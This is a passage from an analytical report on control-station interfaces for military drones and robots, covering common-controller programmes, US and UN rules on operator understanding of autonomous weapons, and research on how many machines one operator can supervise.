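Civil aviation may get further on a narrower problem. The standards organization ASTM is preparing a *New Practice for UAS Ground Control System Human Factors*. Its drafters are to review existing guidance for crewed and uncrewed aviation and extract the minimum requirements for a control station whose crew cannot see the automated aircraft directly. These could become a solid base for military drones too. However, the document leaves the control of several aircraft to other documents and does not cover ground robots or boats, so the soldier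 with three machines would need a good deal more than it provides.

### One control station for several aircraft

A common controller makes sense only if the operators of different vehicles do much the same work. *Design of a Common UAS Operator Interface* (Alicia, Plumlee and colleagues, 2009) compared the Air Force's existing task analyses for operators of two large US drones, the Predator and the Global Hawk, and counted the tasks they shared.

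| Phase | Predator tasks | Global Hawk tasks | Tasks in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission planning | 8 | 13 | 7 |
| Handover between control stations | 43 | 40 | 29 |
| Change of operator | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| En route | 27 | 30 | 26 |
| Recovery | 25 | 24 | 18 |
| Emergencies | 28 | 28 | 28 |

In total, the common tasks make up about four fifths of each operator's list. Alicia and colleagues call handover the phase with the least in common, but by their figures planning has less. The complete match in emergencies is the most encouraging result, because an operator under stress has the least time to remember which aircraft is on the screen.

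The count makes the case for a common interface look stronger than it is. The team left out the missions themselves because the two aircraft had little in common there, and it did not study sensor operators. Operators can also perform the same listed task very differently. Global Hawk and Predator operators shared 18 recovery tasks, for example, even though the Global Hawk landed automatically and the Predator was landed by hand.

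The team recommended a common interface for the shared tasks and separate modules for the rest. It also consulted two experts, who wanted physical switches for altitude, airspeed and heading, and menus no more than one layer deep where possible. They suggested a coloured border around the display for each mode, such as navigation or weapons. Such a border would be cheap and easy to standardize, and would directly address mode confusion. The paper proposed these features without testing them.

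The US Army went further and fielded a common station, standardizing the shelter, workstations and software as one product. Crews fly several types of drone from this Universal Ground Control Station, which sits on the back of a truck. Shephard's *MUSIC 2011* (2011) reported a successful trial that September, after which the Army planned to issue the station first with the Shadow drone and then with the larger Gray Eagle. The manufacturer's page, Textron Systems' *Universal Ground Control Station*, adds a third aircraft, the Hunter.

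Crews disliked parts of the new station. *MQ-1C Gray Eagle UAS*, a report by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), covers a 2015 test in California in which a Gray Eagle company flew 1,147 hours. Operators rated the controls for two data links "not acceptable". One of these links relays data through another aircraft, and setting it up took 93 steps, down from 130 in an earlier test. A thumb-operated pointer had replaced the previous station's trackball. Operators found it unresponsive, and its cursor drifted after a period without use. They also had to type in most of the data for each mission.

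The radar and the camera had separate controls and displays. DOT&E recommended showing the radar's detections on the same map as the aircraft and the area in the camera's view. Without that, an operator has to combine two pictures mentally, even though both come from the same aircraft and appear on the same "universal" station. Evidently, the parts of a common controller can still be unstandardized.

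The same test found the station's shelter better than its predecessor and the unit effective at reconnaissance. Crews found and reported enemy vehicles in 42 of the 48 mission segments in which at least one was in the search area. So the interface was a burden but did not stop the crews from doing their job. Some of the burden persisted. DOT&E's *MQ-1C Gray Eagle UAS* for 2018 reports that crews still entered most pre-mission data by hand, and attributes most of the radar's aborts to operator error and complicated procedures.

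Anderson, Mueller and colleagues (2017) were harsher in *Next Generation Universal Ground Control System HMI Design*. They called the interface 1980s technology that was neither intuitive nor scalable, and said its closed design made it hard to adapt. They designed five replacements and showed them to five drone operators and five cadets from the US Military Academy. Ten people's opinions of prototypes can guide design, but cannot show that crews would fly better with a new screen. The test office's findings are stronger evidence because they come from crews who had worked with the equipment for weeks.

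The Army then began moving the controls out of the truck. In January 2021, the Army and General Atomics, the Gray Eagle's manufacturer, flew the aircraft for 3.8 hours from an Army laptop, according to ASDNews' *Army Uses GA-ASI SC2 to Control Gray Eagle Extended Range UAS* (2021). The manufacturer suggested that its software could replace the universal station. Before the old common interface had satisfied its users, the Army also planned a new one, the Scalable Control Interface. This program would provide a "common user interface" for several types of aircraft and run on devices soldiers already use for command.

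### Controllers for air, land and sea

Soldiers on foot cannot carry a truck-mounted shelter, so the Army has also pursued smaller controllers. An early one was the Common Controller of Future Combat Systems, a large Army modernization programme. The reporter Ann Roosevelt wrote in *Defense Daily* that it was meant to replace the separate controllers of the programme's drones and ground robots. By October 2010 the programme was defunct. The controller survived for a time, and Lockheed Martin had redesigned it in response to users' comments, as Shephard's *AUSA 10* (2010) reported. The list of vehicles it was planned to control had shrunk to one small ground robot and one small drone.

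QinetiQ's Tactical Robot Controller had a similar aim. In a demonstration for the Army in the summer of 2017, it controlled a Raven drone, a Talon-class ground robot and some ground sensors. The company told C4ISRNET that the Raven provided an overhead view while the operator took control of whichever vehicle was needed. The demonstration showed that one device could control different kinds of vehicles, but not that one person could safely supervise them all.

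The demonstration did not settle the Army's choice. Defense Daily's *Army Studying Potential Universal Robotic Controller, Details Plans For Fielding Ground Robots* later reported that the service had only begun to assess what it might require of a controller for all its robots. In March 2021, DIU issued *Soldier Robotic Controller Program*, a call to industry for a device that could control both air and ground systems. Tomahawk Robotics supplied a controller under that name.

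The Navy had several common controllers at once, even as a shared software architecture spread among them. A 2016 Pentagon briefing published by NDIA lists programmes that were adopting the UAS Control Segment architecture, the scheme for organizing a station's software. They include the Common Control Station and the separate Multi-Operator Control Unit (MOCU), which is control software from the Navy's information warfare engineers. The list also includes separate control stations for the Fire Scout and Triton drones, and the Army's universal station.

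Four officers and sailors at the Naval Postgraduate School studied the problem from the operator's side in *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (Tharrett, Pittaluga et al., 2020). They worked with the company Autonodyne, whose RCU-1000, a common control station for small drones of different makes, runs on an Android device. By comparison, the 2011 profile had asked for a serial port and at least three physical buttons on a handheld controller but no touch screen, which suggests how fast detailed hardware rules can age.

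Tharrett and colleagues warned that special operations forces were focusing too much on new technology and too little on how people would use it. They argued that a cumbersome interface distracts the operator from the battlefield, and recommended fitting the interface to each person's measured strengths and weaknesses, for example by presenting information through sound or touch instead of sight. This recommendation is hard to reconcile with a presentation standard, because a soldier who picks up a wounded colleague's personalized controller may not be able to read it. A standard could allow for both by fixing a few elements, such as the stop command and the mode display, and leaving the rest adjustable.

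### The programmes of 2026

The separate US efforts that Shephard reported in October 2026 differ in emphasis. DefenseScoop reported, for instance, that Special Operations Command planned in August to test open mission-autonomy software. Such software governs how vehicles carry out a mission, and a command can use the same software on several vehicles and still buy different screens.

The U.S. Army is making the broadest attempt to standardize. Its *CPE Mission Autonomy Overview* (2026), a briefing from its new office for autonomous systems, stresses common software, hardware and control. The Army has also asked makers of small drones how they plan to adopt its Uncrewed Vehicle Control software. If the makers agree, soldiers could get one screen for many drones. Commanders of the Army's manoeuvre forces want air and ground robots to share a user interface and hardware within five to fifteen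 years, according to Defense Daily's *Army Maneuver Leaders Want Common Controller, More Autonomy To Effect Robotic-Enabled Formations*.

The Army's written standards still deal with connections. Its drone interoperability profiles cover data links, networks, command messages and sensor data (U.S. Army, 2026). More than 650 people from over 100 organizations take part in the working group that maintains them. The newer of the two sets of profiles adds autonomous behaviours and lets one station handle several aircraft at once. The Army also offers manufacturers software for testing their command messages and sensor products. The Army lists no profile for screens and no test of whether operators understand them.

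NAVAIR's *Unmanned Common Controller (UCC) for the United States Marine Corps* (2026), a notice to industry that first appeared in January, describes a portable device that would control drones from different makers and perhaps, later, ground systems. It names STANAG 4586 and MAVLink as examples of suitable message standards but names no standard for the interface. NAVAIR asks vendors to describe their own screens and steps for planning a mission, with screenshots if they have them.

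Some of the questions come close to a performance requirement. NAVAIR asks how long novices and trained military operators each need to become proficient. It also asks how many operators it takes to control and monitor two to five aircraft with cameras, and how that number grows with more aircraft. It does not say what answer would be good enough, because the notice is market research and does not commit the government to anything. It also does not ask vendors to show that an operator in charge of five aircraft knows what each is doing.

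## Policy and legal requirements that operators understand the system

Governments have also approached the problem through weapons policy and law. The resulting rules are mostly performance requirements. They carry more authority than an engineering profile but are much shorter, often a single line.

### Three duties in a US directive

The rule that binds US forces is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous ones, which attack targets that an operator has chosen. It excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not protect the soldier whose three machines are only searching the river. Suppose, then, that the quadcopter carries a weapon and has orders to attack military trucks on the bridge. Its interface now has three duties:

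- It must be "readily understandable to trained operators", for example by showing which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform.
- It must give transparent feedback on the system's status.
- It must provide clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate the system's functions.

The stated purpose is to let operators make informed and appropriate decisions about attacking targets. The paragraph sets no time limit, error rate or pass mark for any of the duties.

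A tester could check the first duty by stopping a simulated mission without warning, blanking the screen, asking operators what they must do next and what the drone will do, and comparing their answers with the drone's own plan. Someone would first have to decide how quickly operators must answer, how many must be right, and how much training they may have had. The limit on training matters most, because operators can learn to understand almost any screen after enough weeks in a classroom, and a service with a bad interface can lengthen the course instead of improving the interface. The directive makes this easier by also requiring the services to certify that operators have been trained.

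Feedback on status is easier to test, because part of the testing needs no operator. Engineers can cut off a sensor, drain the battery or make the drone change mode, and then compare the screen with the drone's internal log. They would still have to find out whether operators notice the change, and they would need a definition of "status", which the paragraph does not give. A screen could correctly show that the drone is searching but omit that it has begun to classify farm tractors as trucks. A buyer would probably count the misclassification as status, but a manufacturer might not.

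The third duty requires clear procedures but not quick ones. Setting up one of the Gray Eagle's data links took 93 steps, and each of them could have been clear. A useful test would give operators another task, time them from the order to its effect, and check that the right function had stopped. The duty's reference to "functions" is helpful because the soldier could switch off the drone's ability to attack and leave it flying, which is safer than dropping an armed aircraft on the children below. However, the duty does not specify which functions need their own switch.

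The Pentagon has assigned officials to write the missing tests. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for everything in these weapons except the AI, and works with the chief digital and AI officer on requirements for the AI. An interface may not fit neatly into either category, because its stop button is an ordinary component but a label reading "truck, 80 per cent" comes from a trained model. The operational test office that examined the Gray Eagle oversees standards for realistic trials. It does look at interfaces, but the Gray Eagle crews' ratings of one control station do not set a threshold that later stations must meet.

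Senior officials also review most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and before fielding. They do not have to review operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. The interface requirements still apply to those weapons, whose operators may have only seconds to understand what the screen shows.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

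On 5 June 2026 the White House issued NSPM-11, a national security presidential memorandum. It ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, according to a letter to the defence secretary from Senator Gallego's office (2026). The deadline was 3 September. The Pentagon appears to have published no revision by early December, so the 2023 wording, including the interface duties, is still the latest public version.

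The senator, Ruben Gallego, quotes the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". He worries that a hasty revision will speed up fielding, compress testing, or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. None of his six questions is about interfaces, but his worry about testing applies directly to them. The three duties set no thresholds, so how much they require in practice depends on the trials. A revision could weaken the requirement without changing the wording on interfaces, by shortening the trials in which operators would discover that they do not understand the screen.

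### What the UN talks ask of interfaces

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. A group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons has met under it since 2017 and decides by consensus.

In 2019 the group adopted a set of guiding principles, one of which concerns human-machine interaction. As Puscas quotes it, this interaction "may take various forms" and may occur at various stages of a weapon's life. It should ensure that any use of the weapon complies with international law, and its quality and extent should depend on factors such as the operational context and the weapon's capabilities. The principle contains no specific requirements for the operator's interface. A government could argue that the important interaction took place when engineers programmed the target types, and give the soldier little more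 than an on switch.

A later draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, is more direct. Under this draft, states "should provide" instructions, training and "understandable human-machine interfaces" to promote accountability and reduce the risk of unintended attacks. It does not specify who must understand the interface or what they must understand. The US directive is also vague, but it at least treats status and shutdown separately, and it already binds the armed forces that apply it.

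Other parts of the December draft affect the interface without mentioning it. Under the draft, states should ensure that the people responsible can anticipate and control a weapon's effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, and it should allow timely deactivation "and/or" have a mechanism that destroys or disables it automatically. For the armed quadcopter, this suggests a planning screen where the operator sets at least four limits, and a request for approval if the drone needs to exceed one. The "and/or" means that a stop button is not guaranteed. A drone that disables itself after twenty minutes would satisfy the provision, even if the operator could not stop it when children arrived after ten.

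The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomed the provision on interfaces, instructions and training. Its *Statement on Box V* (2026) describes users' "functional understanding" of a weapon as a key component of meaningful human control.

The group's drafts have differed on whether weapons must also be explainable. An earlier draft called for their effects to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable "to those responsible for their use". The December version dropped this, and Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) asked for its return. By August the four qualities were back in the draft, but applied to the weapon's operation and functioning, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). A weapon might meet that requirement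 if engineers could explain its behaviour from a log after the attack. A requirement that it be explainable to the person responsible for using it would be more likely to change the operator's screen.

The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026. The chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarized it a week later, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records. He listed a requirement for control and human judgement, measures to make a weapon's use and effects understandable, and measures on accountability, but he did not mention interfaces. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. The final version may therefore not include the December line on interfaces.

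The report's definition of these weapons covers a "combination" of weapons and other components "operating together". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that this combination may change from one attack to the next. One sensor may find the target, a program elsewhere may confirm it, and whichever weapon is nearest may fire. Each component may have its own operator and screen. A rule requiring "the interface" to be understandable would then have to specify which operator's interface it means and whether anyone must be able to see the whole chain.

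The review conference did not take up such details, and its decision, as reported, contains no requirement for interfaces. After talks that ran past their deadline, the parties agreed on 21 November to launch the "elaboration" of an international instrument over the next two years. Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to US and Russian opposition.

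Governments also disagree on whether an instrument should go into such detail. Russia told the September meeting that human control is important but that each state should choose its forms and methods, which would leave little room for a common interface. Austria warned the same meeting against a multitude of national approaches. Even a treaty that contained the December line would leave most of the detail to the people who buy weapons. Procurement is the stage at which requirements for human-machine interaction get specified, according to a notice for a side event by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. UNODA, the UN disarmament office, lists the event among the meetings of March 2026.

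### Findings of the UN disarmament institute

The 2022 study by Puscas for the UN's disarmament research institute shows why an "understandable" system is harder to achieve than the short draft suggests. It distinguishes three ways to control an autonomous weapon, which are restricting the weapon itself (for example, its types of target), restricting where it operates, and supervising it during use. The interface matters most for the third, because it lets the operator step in when the other two fail or when events on the ground overturn the assumptions behind the plan. The children's presence at the river is such an event, since nobody setting the drone's limits that morning knew they would be there.

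Puscas concludes that an interface gives operators effective control only if it is highly usable and they are adequately trained. Both conditions become harder to meet as weapons take over more functions, because the interface and the training become more complex. Operators may trust the machine too much or too little, and AI makes both errors more likely. If a weapon continues to learn after delivery, its operators may need new kinds of training to keep their understanding of it accurate, and an earlier training certificate would be weak evidence that they still understand it.

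Designers can add dashboards that reveal part of an AI system's reasoning. Puscas considers such efforts important, but they also give the operator more to interpret, which can compromise control. Explainability can therefore make an interface harder to understand, although on a simple reading of the UN drafts the two goals appear to support each other. A drone that displays twelve reasons for classifying a vehicle as a truck is more explainable than one that displays two, but it may be harder to understand when the operator has only four seconds.

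These conclusions are based on published research and interviews with eight experts, and several of the examples come from the car industry. They show what a standard would have to address, but not how often soldiers misunderstand a weapon's screen.

### Control, judgement or command

Governments and researchers have proposed different terms for the human role. The campaign group Article 36 proposed "meaningful human control" over the critical decisions in using lethal force. The UN experts later adopted "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which allows the human role to vary with the circumstances. In 2026 Hepworth and colleagues proposed "meaningful human command", in which a person directs a machine somewhat as a commander directs a subordinate.

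None of the three comes with a screen design. The table gives a plausible reading of each for the armed quadcopter at the bridge.

| Term | What the soldier would need before an attack | What the soldier would need during it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | A view of the proposed target and its surroundings, time to study it, and a way to approve or refuse | A live picture and a stop control that acts before the weapon strikes |
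| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Limits on target type, area, duration and number of attacks, with a forecast of what the drone might hit within them | A warning when circumstances no longer match the plan, and a stop control where there is time to use one |
| Meaningful human command | Fields for the purpose, the desired end state, the rules and the acceptable risk, and the drone's plan for meeting them | Progress towards the end state, departures from the plan, and requests for a decision |

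Critics of meaningful human control object that its meaning is unsettled, and Puscas notes that it has unresolved theoretical, practical and legal ambiguities. Hepworth and colleagues argue that the concept also assumes machines with little autonomy and encourages micromanagement, which would waste the military advantage of more capable machines.

Speed is another problem. During the September talks, Singapore objected to a proposal that people retain the capacity to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. It gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and nobody could intervene meaningfully, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). An "approve" button in those seconds would record consent without giving the operator time to judge. The objection is strong for a ship under missile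 attack but much weaker for the drone at the bridge, where a pause of half a minute might do little harm. The ICRC told the same meeting that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. They may be able to control its effects by setting tight limits beforehand.

The phrase "context-appropriate" allows for both cases. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked in 2025 whether people could exercise such judgement and control indirectly, before a weapon selects its target. If they can, the screen used for planning may matter more than the one used during the operation. Human Rights Watch considered the choice between this term and "meaningful human control" less important than an explicit ban on weapons that inherently lack such control. The choice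 matters a good deal to designers, however, because "meaningful human control" points towards approving each attack, while "context-appropriate" may allow a soldier to set the limits and then stop supervising the weapon.

The phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" drew opposing objections. Israel said in September that coupling the two words invites people to read them as requiring continuous control. It preferred "control and human judgment", the order the chair used when he presented the final report. The United Kingdom also favoured this order, arguing that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a lawful attack may need. On that view, a boundary in the drone's software counts as control even if the soldier cannot move it during the flight. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted "human" to apply to both judgement and control. Bangladesh warned that indirect control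 could become merely remote or procedural.

Just before the report's adoption, Turkey said that, under its reading, the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control, according to a United Nations transcript. It also said that nothing in the report should oblige anyone to share source code or training data. That position could limit how much a buyer learns about the software behind a screen.

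The governments also disagreed about the measures that would give the phrase practical content. The ICRC maintained that all of them are necessary, although the measures set no maximum area or duration. Canada did not regard them as existing obligations or think that all of them had to be met together. A designer therefore cannot be sure which limits a planning screen must offer. Each armed force would have to decide what its context requires before anyone could test an interface against the phrase.

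Meaningful human command borrows from mission command, an approach in which leaders state their intent and trust subordinates to work out how to achieve it. It appeals in practice because one soldier could direct several machines without specifying every move. It has four functions, each of which could become part of a screen: establishing intent, assigning roles, setting rules and constraints, and monitoring progress.

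The main objection is that a drone is not a subordinate. Mission command depends on mutual trust and shared understanding, and in their own comparison Hepworth and colleagues answer "Yes and No" on whether machines can meet several of its principles. A corporal ordered to keep trucks off the bridge knows to hold fire when children appear beside a truck, even if nobody has said so. The soldier with the quadcopter would have to write that into the drone's rules beforehand or see its plan in time to correct it. The UN experts' 2019 principles also reject language that treats these weapons as human, and the December draft places legal obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not on machines".

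Differences in command practice would also complicate a standard for command screens. Most Western armed forces claim to practise mission command, but Hepworth and colleagues cite research showing considerable differences in how they do it. Two allies could agree on a box labelled "commander's intent" and expect their soldiers to write quite different things in it.

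## How many machines one person can supervise

Directing machines by intent reduces staffing only if one soldier can direct several at once. In 2019, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, said military uncrewed aircraft still normally had at least one operator each. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical operations, cites that figure alongside DARPA's CODE trials, in which one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft. How many machines one person can handle depends on the interface as well as the machines, and researchers have a simple formula for estimating it.

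### The capacity formula

The formula grew out of robotics research at Brigham Young University in the early 2000s. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it keeps working acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working well again.

Suppose the quadcopter at the river can search for 60 seconds before it needs new instructions, and giving them takes the soldier 15 seconds. While it searches, the soldier can serve four similar drones for 15 seconds each before returning to it. One person can therefore handle five:

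Capacity = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5

The added one is the drone that the soldier is serving. Researchers call the result "fan-out".

The calculation assumes that the soldier turns to each drone the moment it needs help and already understands its situation. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) added the time that machines spend waiting. A set of course slides by Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009), *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's*, distinguishes three kinds of wait: while the operator works out and fixes the drone's problem, while the operator deals with other drones, and while the operator takes in a new situation. If the soldier needs 15 seconds to get oriented before helping each drone, every visit takes 30 seconds, and capacity falls to three drones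 (60 ÷ 30 + 1).

That is a drop of 40 per cent, within the range that Cummings and Mitchell found. In their simulation of identical, independent drones, waiting times cut the predicted capacity by up to 67 per cent, and loss of situation awareness caused most of the delay. Capacity still fell by 36 per cent in a highly automated system where the operator dealt only with exceptions. Automation has changed since 2008, but later trials show operators losing time in the same way.

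An unfamiliar interface also reduces capacity. If the soldier needs ten extra seconds to find the right page on another maker's screen, interaction time rises from 15 to 25 seconds. Even with no waiting, the soldier can then supervise only three of the same drones instead of five. Olsen and Wood point out in *Fan-out* that a quicker interface raises capacity. Spoken orders are one possible way to make an interface quicker. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) treat the time available for other robots as dependent on both autonomy and interface design. A maker therefore cannot sensibly quote a capacity for a drone without naming the control station.

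The soldier at the river has three different machines, so a single neglect time can't describe them all. Olsen and Goodrich's attention demand measures the share of the soldier's time that each machine takes, and these shares can be added together. The figures below are invented and based on the assumption that separate interfaces add 15 seconds to each visit, because the soldier has to find the controls and remember how they work.

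| Machine | Neglect time | Visit with a common interface | Share of soldier's time | Visit with separate interfaces | Share of soldier's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 60 s | 15 s | 20% | 30 s | 33% |
| Ground robot | 40 s | 20 s | 33% | 35 s | 47% |
| Boat | 180 s | 20 s | 10% | 35 s | 16% |
| Total | | | 63% | | 96% |

A common interface leaves the soldier about a third of the time to look around, use the radio and think, while separate interfaces leave almost none. This is the best numerical case for a common interface, but it depends on how large the penalty is for switching between interfaces. The main studies of capacity don't measure that penalty, because their operators used one interface throughout.

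### Where the assumptions fail

The simple formula works when the machines are independent, they need attention at a steady rate, and nothing unexpected happens. Combat can violate all three conditions at once. When the quadcopter finds an armed group on the west bank, the soldier may have to stop the robot, move the boat and send the quadcopter for a closer look.

Jamming can also put several machines in trouble at once. Suppose all five drones from the first example lose their position and each needs help within 20 seconds. The soldier can help one immediately and a second after 15 seconds, but can't start on the third until 30 seconds, so an operator with a calculated capacity of five can rescue only two. The average neglect time doesn't reflect this risk because it describes a period when the drones needed help at different times.

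Cooperating machines, such as a group of drones, may need time to settle into formation after an order, and an operator who intervenes too early can disrupt the formation. More attention could then make the group perform worse, which the formula cannot represent.

The number of machines also changes during a fight. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drones. One drone vanished during each clip, and the viewers had to name its colour and rate their workload. Compared with when the number of drones had not changed, workload tended to be the same or higher after a small fall and the same or lower after a small rise. This pattern disappeared when the number changed by eight or more, but large increases made the answers less accurate. So a soldier who has just lost two of ten drones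 may find the remaining eight harder to follow than if there had been eight from the start. The effects were modest, however, and the viewers did not have to control the drones.

The order in which the operator serves the machines also matters. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reports simulations in which robots surveyed an area much faster under a better scheduling rule than when the operator served them in order of arrival. The largest manageable team was always at least as big as the fan-out estimate. These results suggest that an interface could raise capacity by recommending which machine to serve next. This would not cancel the losses that Cummings and Mitchell found, because better scheduling cannot help an operator who has misunderstood what a drone is doing.

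Researchers are still revising the formula. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports a new model that is more accurate than the usual ones based on neglect time.

### From demonstrations to a hundred robots

Much of the older research was about what was possible. A NATO research group called HFM-170 gathered fifteen demonstrations of ways to supervise several uncrewed vehicles. Demonstrations can show that a technique works, but results from different vehicles and tasks don't establish how many vehicles one operator can supervise.

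Hocraffer and Nam (2017) analysed 27 papers in *A meta-analysis of human-system interfaces in unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV) swarm management*, the best-known review of interfaces for drone swarms. According to Ernst and colleagues, who study cockpit interfaces for fighter pilots with escorting drones, the review's conclusions favoured customizing interfaces for the user and the mission. If those conclusions are right, a measure of how many drones one person can supervise on one mission may not apply to another.

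DARPA's OFFSET programme then tried much larger numbers, aiming for swarms of up to 250 air and ground robots. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied two people who took turns as swarm commander at the programme's last field exercise, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Their paper, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, answers its title question with "Yes!" Another OFFSET system, described in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), was brought to the same exercise to test whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles.

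In the system that Adams and colleagues studied, the commander wore a virtual-reality headset and looked down on a model of the training town. The commander could point at a building and order the swarm to survey it, and software then chose nearby vehicles with suitable cameras. Large groups of vehicles launched at the start, following a mission plan written beforehand.

One person could not have attended to so many vehicles individually. At 15 seconds a visit, the formula gives a capacity of 100 only if each machine can work alone for almost 25 minutes, and the drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. The commander supervised tasks instead. On 16 November, for example, the opening plan had eight tasks, each using several vehicles. During the first 35 minutes, the commander deployed 74 different real vehicles, many of them more than once.

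The figure of 100 also has caveats. Later in the same shift, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, but some were simulated and not all were active at the same time. The next day, more than 100 vehicles had tasks at once, but all of them were simulated, and the team was struggling with network failures.

Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds over twelve shifts, mainly from heart rate, breathing, posture and voice. Only 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, about 3 per cent, were above the overload threshold. But the share was 16 per cent on 16 November, when the team tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible while visitors watched.

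The commander's workload peaked during that period, while the commander was trying to find out which vehicles were stuck above the launch area and whether the returning ones had finished their tasks or been knocked out by the simulated enemy. Later that morning, the commander was overloaded for three and a half minutes while working out how many vehicles were still active and how many needed new batteries. Cummings and Mitchell had described this kind of situation-awareness delay thirteen years before the exercise, which used a far more automated system.

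The software also sometimes assigned real drones when the team wanted only simulated ones. Because a mistake could have endangered staff near the launch area, the commanders then had to select vehicles one by one. One described being "stuck in the mud", unable to attend to anything at a higher level. An operator who supervises many machines through group orders can therefore manage far fewer after losing trust in the software that forms the groups. Delayed position reports could have a similar effect, and one commander recalled "flying blind" when they fell half a minute behind.

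The trial is impressive evidence that one person can give useful orders to a very large group of machines, but much weaker evidence of what an ordinary soldier could do. Both commanders had helped develop the system and normally used it for several hours a week. Other people changed batteries, watched for safety problems and relayed messages. Printed tags stood in for enemies and civilians, which made them easier to recognize than they would be in war. Four of the twelve shifts took place in a hotel conference room with only simulated vehicles.

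The workload estimates also lack a direct measure of visual workload, which was probably one of the heaviest demands. The eye tracker did not fit with the headset, so the researchers estimated visual workload from a model of a person supervising a single aircraft. They also did not test whether the commanders knew what their vehicles were doing, so a commander with a comfortably low workload could have missed a problem.

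### Six pilots and a virtual sand table

The 2026 FleetScape study by Xu and colleagues did test awareness, with fewer machines and an easier mission. Its six pilots wore a mixed-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the five buildings under inspection in the room around them. Each pilot worked with five, ten and fifteen drones in separate seven-minute sessions. Three times in each session, the researchers froze the simulation, hid the interface and asked the pilot what was happening and what would happen next.

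Before the main test, Xu and colleagues used the capacity formula to choose the fleet sizes. They timed pilots doing three jobs. Responding to a drone that was ready to take off took about 5 seconds, taking manual control took 38, and planning a new route took 51. Weighted by how often each job would arise, the average was 24.8 seconds. Each drone would need attention about every 263 seconds, so one pilot could handle 263 ÷ 24.8, or 10.6 drones. (The interval of 263 seconds already covers the whole cycle, so this version does not add one.)

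The table shows how much of a pilot's time each fleet would take, based on those figures, followed by the study's average results. The awareness scores run from 0 to 1, and workload is on a ten-point scale.

| Measure | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's time needed, by the formula | 47% | 94% | 142% |
| Awareness of the drones' status | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
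| Workload | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Inspection points covered by the fleet | 198 | 382 | 482 |

The upper end of Xu and colleagues' range of five to ten drones looks too high. Almost all of the decline in pilots' awareness of the drones' status occurred as the fleet grew from five to ten, before it reached the calculated limit. One licensed pilot said that "five will be comfortable, 10 will be pushing it". The study had only six pilots and their scores varied widely, so its results don't establish a precise limit.

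Fifteen drones covered the most points, so the best number is different when judged by output. Each drone covered fewer points on average, but overload may not be the main reason. The site had only 532 points, so if each point counted once, fifteen drones could average no more than about 35. An army would choose fifteen drones if it judged the interface by area inspected, but five if it cared most about noticing a drone in trouble.

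The calculated limit also depends heavily on how often things go wrong. Xu and colleagues assumed that each drone would lose satellite positioning 0.4 times in seven minutes. With two losses instead and nothing else changed, the same formula would give a limit of about four drones. They call 10.6 an upper bound under reliable autonomy.

### What a standard could specify

In 2021, US civil regulations barred one person from operating more than one small drone at a time, and ASSURE (2021), a research alliance working for the aviation regulator, was building models to help revise that limit. A limit of one is easy to enforce because nobody has to measure the operator's capacity. A higher limit is harder to justify because, as Hunt and colleagues explain, the manageable number varies with the task, the way the operator gives orders and the behaviour of the swarm. They consider a universal figure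 impractical, and the evidence supports them. One study arrived at five to ten drones and another at 100 robots.

A standard could adopt a test instead, in the form of a performance requirement. For the soldier at the river, it might read as follows:

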